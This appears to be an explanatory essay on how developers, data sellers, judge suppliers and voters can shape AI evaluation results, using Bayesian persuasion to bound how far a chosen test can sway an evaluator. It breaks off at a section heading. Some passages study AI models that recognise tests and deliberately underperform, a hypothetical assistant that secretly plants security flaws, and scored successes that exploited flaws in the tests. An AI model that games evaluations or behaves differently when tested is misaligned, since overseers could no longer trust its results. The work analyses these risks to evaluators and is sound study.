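# Third-party influence over AI evaluation results and the reliability of evaluators

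## What an evaluation result depends on, and who can shape it

An AI evaluation tests an AI model's behaviour and produces a score or a verdict. Developers publish these results when they release a model, and other people then act on them. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) lists some of these people: engineers and managers who choose a model for a product, operators who decide whether it is ready to run, regulators, and journalists who write about the state of the field. Anyone who acts on a result is a relying party. The evaluator is the person, organisation or other AI model that turns the tested model's behaviour into the result.

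The result depends on the model and on several choices about the test, and the evaluator seldom makes all of those choices. The model's developer may supply software, a company may sell the questions, and members of the public may cast votes. These people and organisations are outside parties, meaning that their choices affect the evaluation but they are neither the evaluator nor the relying party. Some of them gain or lose by the outcome, which gives a relying party reason to ask how much of the score is due to the model and how much is due to them.

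### The parts of a result

Most evaluations use a benchmark. Branford and Kraft adopt a common definition of a benchmark as a set of test data together with a metric, which is the rule that computes a score. For example, a benchmark could consist of 500 mathematics problems with known answers, with the share a model gets right as the metric. Each problem is a test item, and a model that solves 470 of them scores 94%.

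A published number usually leaves much of this out. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) traces the source of the claim that GPT-5 scores 0.994 on MATH. MATH is a family of benchmarks, and the figure, which comes from the firm Artificial Analysis, measures accuracy on one version, MATH-500. Splitting a result like this into six parts helps show who could have influenced it.

| Part | A choice that can move the result | Who usually makes it |
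|---|---|---|
| Model version | Which release, how much reasoning it may do, which company hosts it | Developer, hosting company, evaluator |
| Test items | Subject, difficulty, wording | Academic groups, testing organisations, data sellers |
| Harness | Tools, memory, retries, budget | Testing organisation, sometimes the developer |
| Evaluator | Person, program or AI model; scoring instructions | Testing organisation, supplier of the AI model, voters |
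| Rule for combining scores | Average, best of several attempts, weights | Benchmark author or leaderboard operator |
| Publication | Which results appear, and with what detail | Developer or testing organisation |

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science joins nine countries and the European Union. Its guide, *Best Practice*, warns that different hosting companies may serve the same underlying model with materially different capabilities. A model's name therefore does not fully identify what was tested. The guide also expects third-party evaluators to use test items that someone else wrote.

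The harness is the software that presents tasks to a model, gives it tools and memory, and collects its answers. It matters most when a task takes many steps. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives the example of a model that may finish a task in a harness that saves progress and retries failed actions, but never completes it in a simpler one. A larger budget can also improve results. When the UK's AI Security Institute raised the limit in a simulated cyberattack from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), performance rose by up to 59% and was still rising at the top of that range.

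Scoring answers can be trivial, as with a multiple-choice test, or require judgement. Many organisations now give that work to a judge model, an AI model that grades the outputs of other models. For example, a judge might receive an explanation of photosynthesis written for a ten-year-old, along with a rubric that says what an answer must contain to earn each mark from 1 to 5, and return a 4. Decisions about what counts as success can affect a result as much as any harness. METR, a research organisation that tests advanced models, first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a skilled person about 13 hours. According to OpenAI, human reviewers then found that some of the successes exploited flaws in the tests, and when METR stopped counting these, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

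A judge can also compare. In a pairwise comparison, a person or a judge model sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. The usual way to turn many such picks into a ranking is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each tested model a positive strength *s* and sets

P(A beats B) = *s*(A) / (*s*(A) + *s*(B)).

If A has strength 6, B has 2 and C has 1, then A should beat B in 75% of comparisons and B should beat C in 67%. The formula also predicts that A should beat C in 86%, even if nobody ever compared those two. In practice, the leaderboard's operator starts with the votes and searches for the strengths that make them most probable. Because the strengths are estimated together, votes on one pair can shift the standing of a model outside that pair.

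The rule for combining scores can change a result more than anything else in the table. Suppose a model solves an item in 30% of its attempts. Averaged over attempts, its score is 30%. If the rule gives credit when at least one of five attempts succeeds, the expected score is 83%; if most of the five must succeed, it is 16%. The model's behaviour is the same in all three cases, and each score is a correct measure of something different.

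The last stage is publication. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes an arrangement in which OpenAI publishes excerpts from an outside tester's findings in its system cards, the documents that accompany a new model, and has the final say over their content.

A relying party can rarely check any of this against a second result. Reuel and colleagues found that 98.2% of nearly 50,000 pairings of a model with a benchmark had a result from only one party. Where several organisations reported the same metric, 94 of 181 groups of results diverged by more than the study's 5% threshold. These gaps show how much results can vary with the choices an evaluator makes, but they are not evidence of influence, since organisations use different settings and the threshold doesn't account for chance variation. The cause of a gap is also hard to trace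 because reports omit most of the basic settings needed for a rerun. On 180 pairings reported by both a developer and an outside organisation, the developers' entries contained none of these settings and the outside organisations' entries contained 16.6% of them.

### Who makes the choices, and what they want

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) maps six kinds of actor by what each can see. Developers see their own internal tests and user data as well as public scores. Evaluators design tests and publish scores, and may have a conflict of interest when they sell services to the companies they test. Consumers cannot assess most capabilities themselves, so they rely on scores. Regulators work from public scores, audits and incident reports. Funders direct capital to high-scoring developers, which makes a high score worth more. The media choose which results the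 other groups hear about. Some smaller players outside these six groups can also influence results, chiefly data sellers, suppliers of judge models and people who vote on public leaderboards.

Developers are in the strongest position to shape a result because they control the model. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that they decide who gets access and in what form. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) reports that outside testing of the most advanced models typically happens when a developer opts in or pays. Laws so far do little to change this. In the twenty jurisdictions that *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) surveys, 90 of 136 provisions on evaluation provide for self-assessment and 30 allow an independent third party, with some allowing both.

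Standards bodies and AI researchers define "third party" differently. In ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for testing and certification, a first party provides the thing under test, a second party has a user's interest in it, and a third party is independent of the provider and has no user's interest. Buyers are therefore second parties, and so are regulators who act for the public. In writing on AI, "second party" usually means a contractor. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) and *FLARE-AI* (2026) both use it that way and keep "third party" for testers with no such tie. A laboratory that a developer hires is a second party in this usage, but under the ISO vocabulary it may be a third party, or even a first party if the developer controls its work.

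Third-party evaluation is used here in the broad sense of testing by any organisation other than the model's developer. In third-party influence, the third party is someone outside the relation between the evaluator and the relying party. This can be the developer, whom ISO would class as the first party. Third-party evaluation and third-party influence can occur together. METR, a third-party evaluator, marks its work on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol as partnerships in *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, but that label leaves open whether a developer influenced the results. *R-BED* (2026), a framework that grades evidence by how far its producer stands from the system's builders, notes that independence qualifies evidence without making it correct.

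### A working definition of influence

An outside party can have a stake in an evaluation result without influencing it. A workable test for influence is whether the result would differ if the party's interest were reversed and the tested model stayed the same.

Let *r*(*m*, *c*) be the result that model *m* gets under choices *c*. Let *c*(*i*) be the choices that an outside party with interest *i* makes, and *c*(−*i*) the choices it would make with the opposite interest. The party's influence is the difference between *r*(*m*, *c*(*i*)) and *r*(*m*, *c*(−*i*)), averaged over repeated runs if the score varies by chance. Suppose a developer can choose between two reasonable harnesses, one that yields 62 points and one that yields 55. A developer who wants a high score would pick the first, and one who wants a low score would pick the second, so the influence is 7 points. Both scores are real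 and neither choice involves lying, but the definition doesn't establish which score better describes the model.

A weakness of this working definition is that nobody can observe what a party would have done with the opposite interest. Giving the same choice to a party with the opposite stake can sometimes approximate this. The direction of the interest may also be unclear, since a developer presumably wants a high score in programming and a low one on a test of dangerous skills. OpenAI asks evaluators of its models' capabilities to run at least a baseline through Codex, its own coding agent, so the developer supplies part of the harness. Under this definition, the request is not influence if OpenAI would make it whichever way it hoped the score would go, even though the request affects scores.

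Scores can also change for several reasons other than influence. One is honest error. OpenAI lists wrong answer keys, missing files and unreliable tools among the faults that make test problems invalid, and such faults exist regardless of what anyone wants. But if a developer reports the faults that lower its score and not those that raise it, that selective reporting is influence, even if every correction is sound. Another reason is real improvement in the model. The definition of influence holds the model, *m*, fixed, so training a better model doesn't count as influence.

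Contamination, the presence of test items or close copies of them in a model's training data, is harder to classify because it also changes the model. Evaluators can handle it by keeping the trained model as it is and replacing the exposed items with new ones of equal difficulty. Any part of the score that disappears did not reflect general ability. That part counts as influence to the extent that an interested party's choices put those particular items in the test or let the developer see them.

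The tested model may also behave strategically. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) discusses models that might recognise a test and act differently in it, including by deliberately doing badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Apollo Research, another testing organisation, looked for this in GPT-5.5 by suggesting to the model that high scores might block its release. OpenAI reports that the model still answered correctly, but that its written reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs of recognising an alignment test in 52% of those samples, against 0% in the comparison condition. Such behaviour threatens the validity of a result, but it comes from the model being tested, so it falls outside the definition of third-party influence. The same applies, perhaps less comfortably, to the paper's example of Volkswagen cars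 whose software detected emissions tests, since the manufacturer built the deception into the product and did not need to interfere with the test. A result can therefore be free of influence under this definition and still be untrustworthy.

Finally, an expert who picks a hard test will produce lower scores than one who picks an easy test. If neither has a stake in the outcome, there is no interest to reverse. Each expert still has to justify the choice, but on scientific grounds.

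### Four test cases

A developer that pays for a benchmark does not influence it if its makers would have written the same items, scored them the same way and published whatever the funder hoped for. Hiding the items from the developer prevents only one kind of influence, since a funder may still steer the subject towards its model's strengths or decide when the results appear. FrontierMath, the subject of the best-known dispute over a developer-funded benchmark, had fewer protections than a benchmark whose funder never sees the items. Branford and Kraft report that OpenAI and the benchmark's maker kept the funding quiet until OpenAI announced its o3 model, and had only a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the problems.

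The second case is a user who votes for a favourite model on a public leaderboard such as Arena, which ranks models by people's preferences. A voter who reads two unlabelled answers and picks the better one is using the leaderboard as intended, and would vote the same way even if they favoured the other model. A fan who recognises the favourite and votes for it regardless of the answers is exerting a tiny influence on the result, because the vote depends on their loyalty. If one of two models leads by 60 votes to 40, the ratio of their Bradley-Terry strengths is 1.5. One more loyal vote for the leader raises the ratio to 1.53, while the same vote for the rival would lower it to 1.46. A single fan hardly matters, but a few hundred acting together might.

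A regulator's choice of tests may decide the result, but it is not ordinarily outside influence, because the regulator is the relying party and, much like a buyer, selects the evidence it needs for its own decision. Public bodies can also choose tests for others to rely on. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a programme in which the US standards institute, which is not a regulator, acts as evaluator and keeps the test data from models in advance. An agency's choice of tests would be outside influence if the agency had a stake of its own, for example if it wanted a domestic company to pass and chose tests for foreign buyers to trust.

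In the last case, a supplier with no stake in the result updates a judge model without notice. Scores may change suddenly even though the tested model stays the same. This can harm the relying party as much as deliberate interference, but it counts as unreliability because the supplier would have released the same update whatever result it wanted for the tested model. Anyone who depends on an outside scorer faces this risk. Branford and Kraft give the example of RealToxicityPrompts, a widely used benchmark for offensive language that is scored by Perspective API, an outside service due to close. Keeping the judge at a fixed version and saving its logs addresses the risk from a careless supplier, but if the supplier also sells one of the tested models, a different judge is needed as well.

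### From a result to a belief

A relying party wants to draw conclusions about the model from a result, and Bayes' rule is the standard tool for this. It updates a prior, the probability assigned to a claim before seeing the evidence, to a posterior, the probability afterwards. The posterior odds equal the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

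Kovařík and colleagues work through an example in which a company tests a coding assistant. The company thinks the assistant is equally likely to be sound, in which case it always writes secure code, or misaligned, in which case it plants a security flaw in 1% of tasks at random. Ten clean tests only lower the probability of misalignment from 50% to roughly 47%, because a misaligned assistant would pass all ten about 90% of the time. After 1,000 clean tests, the likelihood ratio is 0.99 to the power 1,000, and the odds of misalignment drop to about 1 in 23,000.

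The calculation is only as good as the assumed likelihoods. If a misaligned assistant could recognise tests and behave well in them, it would be certain to pass all 1,000, the likelihood ratio would be 1, and the company would be back at 50%. Even if the model can't recognise tests, a developer with a stake in the result can run batches of ten until one has no failures, then report only that batch. The reported batch is almost no evidence of alignment, but an evaluator who doesn't know how it was selected would take it at face value. Even when an evaluator knows exactly how a test works and applies Bayes' rule correctly, whoever chooses the test can still influence the evaluator's decisions, which economists call Bayesian persuasion.

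## How far a chosen test can move a rational evaluator

Kamenica and Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011) illustrates its model with a prosecutor who decides which forensic tests to order and which witnesses to call, and must report the full outcome to a judge. The same mathematics applies to a developer who picks a safety test and an evaluator who approves or rejects the AI model. Under certain assumptions, it gives an exact limit on how often the developer can win approval.

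### The model

In this game, the sender is an outside party, such as the developer, and the receiver is the evaluator. Both start with the same prior *p* that the AI model is safe, and the game then has four steps.

1. The sender chooses a test. A pass-or-fail test amounts to two numbers, the chance that a safe model passes and the chance that an unsafe one does.
2. The evaluator learns which test the sender chose, and therefore knows its error rates.
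3. The test runs and the evaluator sees the result.
4. The evaluator works out a posterior with Bayes' rule and approves the model if the posterior is at least some threshold *t*.

The sender wants approval whether or not the model is safe. It knows no more about the model than the evaluator does, and it cannot pay the evaluator or falsify the result. It can influence the evaluator only by choosing the test.

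Bayes' rule places one restriction on what the sender can achieve. The average posterior, weighted by how likely each result is, must equal the prior:

P(pass) × posterior after a pass + P(fail) × posterior after a fail = *p*.

*A Theorem on Bayesian Updating* states that a rational agent's expectation of its own posterior is its prior. If an evaluator could predict that a test would make it more confident on average, it should have been more confident already. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that this is the only restriction, so any distribution of posteriors that averages to the prior can be produced by some test. Choosing a test is therefore equivalent to choosing how to spread the evaluator's beliefs around its prior.

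This makes it possible to find the best test with a graph. Put the evaluator's belief μ on the horizontal axis and the sender's payoff at that belief, *v*(μ), on the vertical axis. A test with two results splits the prior into two beliefs, and its expected payoff lies on the straight line that joins the graph at those beliefs, directly above the prior. The sender wants the highest such point. The highest points for all possible priors form the concave envelope of *v*, which is the lowest curve that never dips below the graph and never bends upwards. In symbols, the best achievable payoff is

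*V*(*p*) = the maximum of E[*v*(μ)] over all spreads of beliefs with E[μ] = *p*,

and the sender gains from testing exactly when *V*(*p*) is greater than *v*(*p*).

### A worked example

Suppose the prior probability that a model is safe is 0.3, and the evaluator approves the model if that probability reaches at least 0.5. This is the right threshold if wrongly approving an unsafe model is as bad as wrongly rejecting a safe one. Kamenica and Gentzkow use the same numbers in their courtroom example. Without a test, the evaluator always rejects.

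The sender's payoff is 0 for beliefs below 0.5 and 1 for beliefs of 0.5 or above. The concave envelope of this payoff rises in a straight line from 0 at belief 0 to 1 at belief 0.5, then stays flat. At the prior of 0.3 its height is 0.6, which is the highest average payoff the sender can achieve. The best test therefore produces a belief of 0.5 60% of the time and a belief of 0 otherwise, so that the average belief is still 0.3. This test passes every safe model and 3/7 of unsafe ones. Out of 100 models, 30 are safe and all of them pass, while 70 are unsafe and 30 of those pass. A model that passes is 50% likely to be safe, so the evaluator approves it.

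| Test | Models approved, out of 100 | Unsafe models approved | Safe models rejected | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 0 | 0 | 30 | 70 |
| The sender's best test | 60 | 30 | 0 | 70 |
| A perfect test | 30 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

No test can do better for the sender. Suppose the evaluator approves with probability *a*. Each approval requires a posterior of at least *t*, so approvals add at least *a* × *t* to the average posterior. That average is *p*, and rejections cannot contribute less than zero, so *a* can be at most *p*/*t*, or 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that a sender who communicates with the same receiver in any other way, such as through clever arguments or partial disclosure, gains no more than this.

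The evaluator is right 70% of the time with or without the sender's test, but the test changes the mistakes from rejecting 30 safe models to approving 30 unsafe ones. A public harmed by unsafe models might care a good deal about that change, even though an evaluator who weighs both mistakes equally does not. *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (2026) examines how much the receiver benefits when the sender is an AI system with its own interests. In the approve-or-reject case, the receiver does only as well as it would with no information. It can't do worse, because a rational evaluator can always ignore the test.

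A stricter approval threshold reduces how often the sender can win approval. Suppose the prior probability that a model is safe is 0.3, and approving an unsafe model is nine times as bad as rejecting a safe one. The evaluator then needs a posterior probability of at least 0.9 that the model is safe, so the sender can win approval at most a third of the time. The sender's best test passes only 1 in 21 unsafe models.

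The developer's gain also depends on the decision having a threshold. If the evaluator instead published its posterior as a safety score, and the developer's payoff rose in proportion to that score, every test would give the developer the same expected payoff. If the prior were already 0.6, the evaluator would approve without a test, and no test could raise the developer's expected payoff.

Kamenica and Gentzkow give an example in which a lobbyist commissions research for a politician who sets a policy on a continuous scale. The lobbyist does best with either a fully revealing study or none, depending on how closely its preferences match the politician's. They admit that this fits poorly with the evidence that industry-funded studies tend to favour the industry. They suggest that the audience may not be fully rational, that lobbyists may distort the results afterwards, or that real payoffs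 may differ from those in the example. All three explanations could apply to AI evaluation.

### What the ceiling assumes

The ceiling of 0.6 depends on the evaluator knowing the test's error rates, seeing every result, sharing the sender's prior and updating by Bayes' rule, and on the sender keeping to the test it chose.

The ceiling no longer applies if the evaluator is wrong about the error rates. Suppose it believes that 3/7 of unsafe models pass when in fact all of them do. It will approve every model and be right only 30% of the time. An evaluator that knows it can't check the error rates should expect the developer to choose a test that every model passes, and should therefore ignore the result. Concealing the error rates thus helps the developer only when the evaluator is trusting, and hurts it when the evaluator is suspicious.

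An evaluator that misapplies Bayes' rule can also end up worse off with a test than without one, while a rational evaluator cannot. Kamenica and Gentzkow therefore treat systematic harm to receivers as a sign of limited rationality. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) had language models play both sender and receiver. The receiver was always the small model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and stronger senders such as DeepSeek-R1 moved it considerably further than weaker ones did. However, the senders wrote arguments about controversial claims rather than choosing tests with known error rates, so the experiment doesn't show whether the ceiling holds for such a receiver.

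That the sender keeps to its test is a strong assumption, but Kamenica and Gentzkow point to institutions that enforce something close to this commitment. American prosecutors must disclose material evidence that favours the accused, and major medical journals require researchers to register a clinical trial before enrolling anyone.

*Persuasion via Weak Institutions* relaxes the premise by letting the sender sometimes replace the official report with a message of its choice. In the worked example, suppose the developer can turn any result into a pass 10% of the time, and the evaluator knows this but can't tell when it has happened. The developer's best response is to choose a slightly stricter official test, which passes 36.5% of unsafe models. Replaced results bring the share of unsafe models that pass back to 3/7, and the approval rate stays at 0.6. This works until the developer can replace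 results more than 3/7 of the time. Beyond that, even a perfect official test can't make a pass convincing, and the approval rate drops from 0.6 to zero. A developer may therefore benefit greatly from being unable to tamper with results.

### Why silence can force disclosure

The premise that the evaluator sees every result can be relaxed. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that if the evaluator knows which test the sender ran and the sender cannot forge a result, letting the sender hide results doesn't change the outcome, because the evaluator would treat a missing result as a fail.

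This reasoning goes back to papers that Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom published separately in 1981, in which a sender can withhold information but cannot lie. Suppose a developer knows its model's score, which is equally likely to be 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100, and can publish it or stay silent. If the evaluator assumed that a silent developer's model had the average score of 50, developers with 75 or 100 would publish. The silent ones would then average 25, so a developer with 50 would publish too. The remaining scores, 0 and 25, average 12.5, so a developer with 25 would also publish. Only a developer with 0 has nothing to gain from publishing, so the evaluator can infer that score from silence. It therefore learns the score in every case, even though it cannot require the developer to publish.

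The argument fails if the evaluator is unsure whether a result exists, a case Ronald Dye analysed in 1985. Suppose that half of all developers never ran the test, and that the evaluator can't tell them apart from developers who are hiding a result. The evaluator should then estimate a silent developer's model at about 39, because the silent group mixes untested models, which average 50, with models that scored 0 or 25. Developers with those two scores stay silent because the estimate is higher than their actual score.

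Publication costs have a similar effect. If publishing costs the equivalent of 20 points, a developer whose model scored 10 won't publish just to show that it didn't score 0. To interpret silence, the evaluator must also know which result the developer wants. On a test of willingness to refuse requests, for example, it may not know whether an unpublished score is likely to be high or low.

Even when the argument works, it applies only to information the sender already has. Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2019), in *Mechanism Design for Acquisition of/Stochastic Evidence*, note that in most of the literature on evidence, the sender starts with its evidence and chooses only what to disclose. A developer that can also choose what to find out may pick the test that passes 3/7 of unsafe models. An evaluator that is sceptical of silence will get the result, but its scepticism does not improve the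 test.

To get a better test, the evaluator would have to commit to a stricter standard in advance. Kamenica and Gentzkow observe that a receiver will get full information if it can commit to choosing the sender's worst outcome whenever any doubt remains. In the example, an evaluator that approves only when certain would be right every time. But this promise is hard to keep. If a developer's test left the evaluator 90% sure, rejecting the model would go against the evaluator's own judgement, and a developer who expected it to give in would not choose a perfect test.

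In a review of the field, Kamenica (2019) doubts that the equivalence between full commitment and selective disclosure matters much in practice, because most institutions that economists study already resemble full commitment. AI evaluation may be an exception, since developers often test privately and then decide what to publish.

### Repeated private tests

A developer with its own computers can run a test many times, and an evaluator may not know how many. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (Arieli and Stewart, 2025) models this situation with a sender, here the developer, and a receiver, here the evaluator. The number of experiments the sender can run is random, and only the sender learns it. The sender chooses the experiments, sees all the results, and reveals any subset of them, along with the design of each experiment it reveals. The receiver knows these rules and discounts what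 it sees.

Arieli and Stewart find that, even when the evaluator is suspicious, the sender can still do as well as if it had publicly committed to one test, under two conditions. The sender must always be able to run at least one experiment, and the evaluator must have a response that the sender likes no better than any outcome of the committed test. For a developer who always wants approval, rejection is such a response.

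In the worked example, suppose everyone knows the developer can run five tests. It runs the same test five times and shows the evaluator a pass if there is one. The evaluator will approve only if an unsafe model's chance of getting at least one pass in five is at most 3/7, so each run can pass at most 10.6% of unsafe models. Taken at face value, one pass on such a test would make the model 80% likely to be safe. The evaluator knows it is seeing the best of five, so its belief rises only to 50%, and it approves 60% of the time, as before. The developer's freedom to select results forces it to use a more demanding test, and the two effects cancel. This result depends on the evaluator knowing how likely each number of runs is, because an evaluator that assumed a single run would overrate every pass it saw.

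The first condition matters in this example. If there is a 10% chance that the developer can't run any test, and the evaluator can't verify this, the approval rate can reach only 54%, because a developer with a safe model but no test can't show that the model is safe.

The equilibrium also requires the evaluator to reject the model after a test it did not expect, even if the developer shows a pass on a much stricter test. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* considers the objection that this is unreasonable, because the developer chose its tests before knowing anything, so an unexpected test should count for exactly what it shows. The paper replies that an unexpected choice may change the evaluator's view of how many tests the developer could run, and therefore of what it might be hiding. This shows that rejection can be consistent, but it doesn't show that real evaluators would reject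 the model, and the equilibrium would fail if they didn't.

Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, reach a conclusion less favourable to the sender than Arieli and Stewart's. In their model, the sender first commits to a public experiment and can then run more in private. If the receiver is sufficiently uncertain about the number of extra experiments, and the sender could gain from selective disclosure after its best public experiment, the sender does worse than under full commitment. Arieli and Stewart attribute part of the difference to Dai, Fudenberg and Pei's stricter notion of equilibrium.

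The worked example doesn't meet the second of these conditions. A pass already secures approval and a fail proves that the model is unsafe, so the developer has no use for further tests. But if the evaluator could also grant a limited release, a developer whose public test had earned one could keep testing in private for a result that would justify a full release. The evaluator, expecting this, would discount the results it was shown, and the developer might wish it could prove that it had stopped testing.

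### When the parties start from different beliefs

Developers may well be more confident in their models than outside evaluators are. *Bayesian Persuasion with Heterogeneous Priors* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) studies a sender (here, the developer) and a receiver (the evaluator) who openly disagree before the test but agree on its error rates. Their disagreement does not let the sender produce new combinations of beliefs, because both parties multiply their own prior odds by the same likelihood ratio. The evaluator's posterior therefore determines the developer's.

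With different priors, the developer and the evaluator disagree about how likely each result is. Suppose the developer thinks its model is 80% likely to be safe, while the evaluator still puts the chance at 30%. On the test from the worked example, the evaluator expects to approve the model 60% of the time, while the developer expects approval 89% of the time. If the developer is right about its models, approvals will exceed the ceiling calculated from the evaluator's prior. The developer would also be fairly happy with a perfect test, which it expects to pass 80% of the time.

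A sender can gain from testing even when the receiver is already too optimistic. Alonso and Câmara show this with a politician who wants a bureaucrat to work hard on a project. The project's value is 1, 1.5 or 2, and the bureaucrat's effort equals the value he expects. The politician gives these values probabilities of 85%, 10% and 5%, for an average of 1.1, while the bureaucrat gives them 10%, 40% and 50%, for an average of 1.7. The politician expects that a fully revealing study would reduce his effort to 1.1 on average, so she commissions one that shows only whether the value is 1.5. If it isn't, the bureaucrat concludes that the value is probably 2, and his effort rises to 1.83. The politician thinks this result is 90% likely, so she expects an average effort of 1.8. She gains because she expects the study to rule out the middle value, which the bureaucrat thinks is more likely than she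 does, without showing him whether the value is 1 or 2.

If the sender and receiver shared a prior, the sender could not gain from any test here, because the receiver's effort is proportional to belief. Alonso and Câmara prove that when there are at least three possible states and the receiver's action tracks an expected value, the sender can benefit from some test under almost any disagreement in priors, given mild conditions on the sender's payoff. So even when a graded score has no pass mark, a relying party can't assume that the developer has no interest in shaping it.

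Another problem is that the sender may not know the receiver's prior. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) makes the prosecutor a newcomer who doesn't know how often defendants are guilty, facing an experienced judge who does. The best test in the worked example leaves no room for error about the prior. If the evaluator's prior is 0.25 instead of 0.3, a pass makes it only 44% confident that the model is safe, so it rejects every model. A cautious developer could satisfy an evaluator with either prior by using a test that passes a third of unsafe models, but at the original prior this lowers approvals from 60% to 53%.

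Robertson finds a similar fragility when a judge fears convicting an innocent person more than she values a correct verdict. The prosecutor can benefit from persuasion even when this aversion is extreme, but only if he does not underestimate it. Keeping the exact approval standard private may therefore lead a sender to choose a more informative test, though it also makes the standard harder for others to check.

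### Competing senders

A competitor that wants the model rejected can remove the developer's advantage by running its own public tests. After the developer's test, a model that passes is 50% likely to be safe, which is just enough for approval. The competitor can add a test that confirms a few of these models as safe and leaves the rest just under 50%, so that the evaluator rejects nearly all of them. The developer can respond with another test that raises some of the rejected models back to 50%. As long as any doubt remains, one side gains by adding information, so the only stable outcome is full information. The evaluator then approves exactly the 30% of models that are safe.

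Competition doesn't always work this well. In *Competition in Persuasion*, Gentzkow and Kamenica (2017) find that its effect on the information revealed is ambiguous in general. They identify a condition on the tests available to each sender that is necessary and sufficient for competition to leave the receiver with no less information than collusion would, whatever the senders want. Their *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces* (2017) covers a favourable case, in which each sender can choose any test, including one whose results depend on those of the others. Each sender can then add to what the others reveal but cannot take information away. A competitor that sees only a model's public interface, or an independent tester whose access depends on the developer, is in a much weaker position.

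Two developers who each want their own model chosen have no direct reason to expose faults in each other's tests. *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (2020) analyses senders who compete for one receiver by disclosing information about their own proposals. Each sender discloses more as the number of rivals grows, but full disclosure arises only in the limit of infinitely many senders. AI is far from that limit, since only a handful of developers lead the field.

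*Competition in Persuasion: An Experiment* (2021) tested the theory with people in a laboratory. Two senders revealed more than one, and receivers earned more as a result. The first sender relied less on noisy signals when there was a second. But the senders revealed less than the full information that the theory predicted.

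## How real evaluators differ from a rational agent with a fixed prior

With a prior of 30% and an approval threshold of 50%, the developer in the running example can win approval at most 60% of the time, and the evaluator does no worse than it would without a test. Both results assume that the evaluator has a single prior, updates it by Bayes' rule and acts on the posterior.

Judge models and people can differ from a rational agent with a fixed prior in five ways. Their prior may depend on how a question is worded. They may change their beliefs too much or too little in response to evidence. A supplier can change a judge model's prior by retraining the model. Evaluators may take evidence at face value even though an interested party selected it. Their verdict may not follow from the belief they state. For a language model, "belief" here means a probability that the model states or that researchers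 infer from its output or internal activity.

### Wording that changes the prior

In the standard theory of Bayesian persuasion, the sender can't control the receiver's prior. *Information Design with Large Language Models* (Dütting, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) gives the sender some control over it. The sender first picks a framing, a message that doesn't depend on the facts of the case, such as a slogan or a style of argument. The framing sets the receiver's prior, though the sender can't change which prior a given framing produces. The sender then runs a test, and the receiver updates the new prior by Bayes' rule.

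Suppose only 30% of models are safe, but a developer calls its test a "routine certification check", and this wording raises the evaluator's prior from 0.3 to 0.4. Even if the test passes two thirds of unsafe models along with every safe one, a pass leaves the evaluator 50% confident that the model is safe, which is enough for approval. Out of 100 models, the evaluator approves 77, of which 47 are unsafe, so it is right only 53% of the time. Without the test, it would have rejected every model and been right 70% of the time. The guarantee that a test can't hurt the evaluator therefore no longer holds.

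When the test is fixed, a small change in wording can change an evaluator's decisions by slightly shifting its prior. Suppose a test passes every safe model and half of the unsafe ones, and the evaluator approves a model if it is at least 50% confident that the model is safe. With a prior of 33%, the evaluator is 49.6% confident after a pass, so it rejects every model. With a prior of one third, it is exactly 50% confident after a pass, so it approves about two thirds of models. Dütting and colleagues use the same priors in a courtroom example. They prove that such jumps almost always exist when at least one test result can occur whatever the truth is. If the sender can redesign the test along with the wording, its best payoff changes smoothly, because it can make the test slightly stricter to suit a less favourable prior. They also show that finding the best framing for a fixed test is computationally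 hard in general, though a developer only needs a framing that works, not the best one.

There is long-standing evidence that framing affects people. Tversky and Kahneman found that people chose differently between two responses to a hypothetical disease depending on how the outcomes were described. Ellingsen and colleagues found that players behaved differently in the same game when it was called the "Stock Market Game" instead of the "Community Game", apparently because the name changed their beliefs about other players rather than their preferences. Wording might also change how serious a mistake seems to an evaluator. This would shift the evaluator's approval threshold rather than its prior, but would affect its verdicts in much the same way.

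### Probabilities that do not fit together

A judge model's answers may not fit any single prior if they depend on wording or vary from one chat to the next. Suppose a judge says in one chat that a model is 60% likely to be safe and in another that it is 50% likely to be unsafe. Someone could sell the judge a bet that pays $1 if the model is safe for $0.60, and a bet that pays $1 if it is unsafe for $0.50. The judge would pay $1.10 and get back $1 whether or not the model is safe. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book, and it exists only when the stated probabilities break the basic rules of probability.

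Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, looked for Dutch books in the answers of Gemini-2.5-Pro, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen-2.5-32B. They built 30 scenarios from forecasting questions about politics, the economy, technology and society, ten for each of three rules: the probabilities of all the alternatives must add up to one, an event can't be more likely than a broader event that includes it, and two descriptions of the same event must get the same probability. When the researchers asked each question in a separate chat, violation rates exceeded 50% for almost every combination of model and rule. Asking related questions in a single chat lowered the rates sharply for all three models, to 10% for Gemini and one scenario in 30 for Gemma.

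The rule about descriptions is the most relevant to wording, although some of the violations may come from random variation between chats. Either way, an organisation that scores each item in a new chat can't assume that all the verdicts come from one prior. The models did better within a single chat, which suggests that they can apply the rules when they see their earlier answers.

### The martingale test

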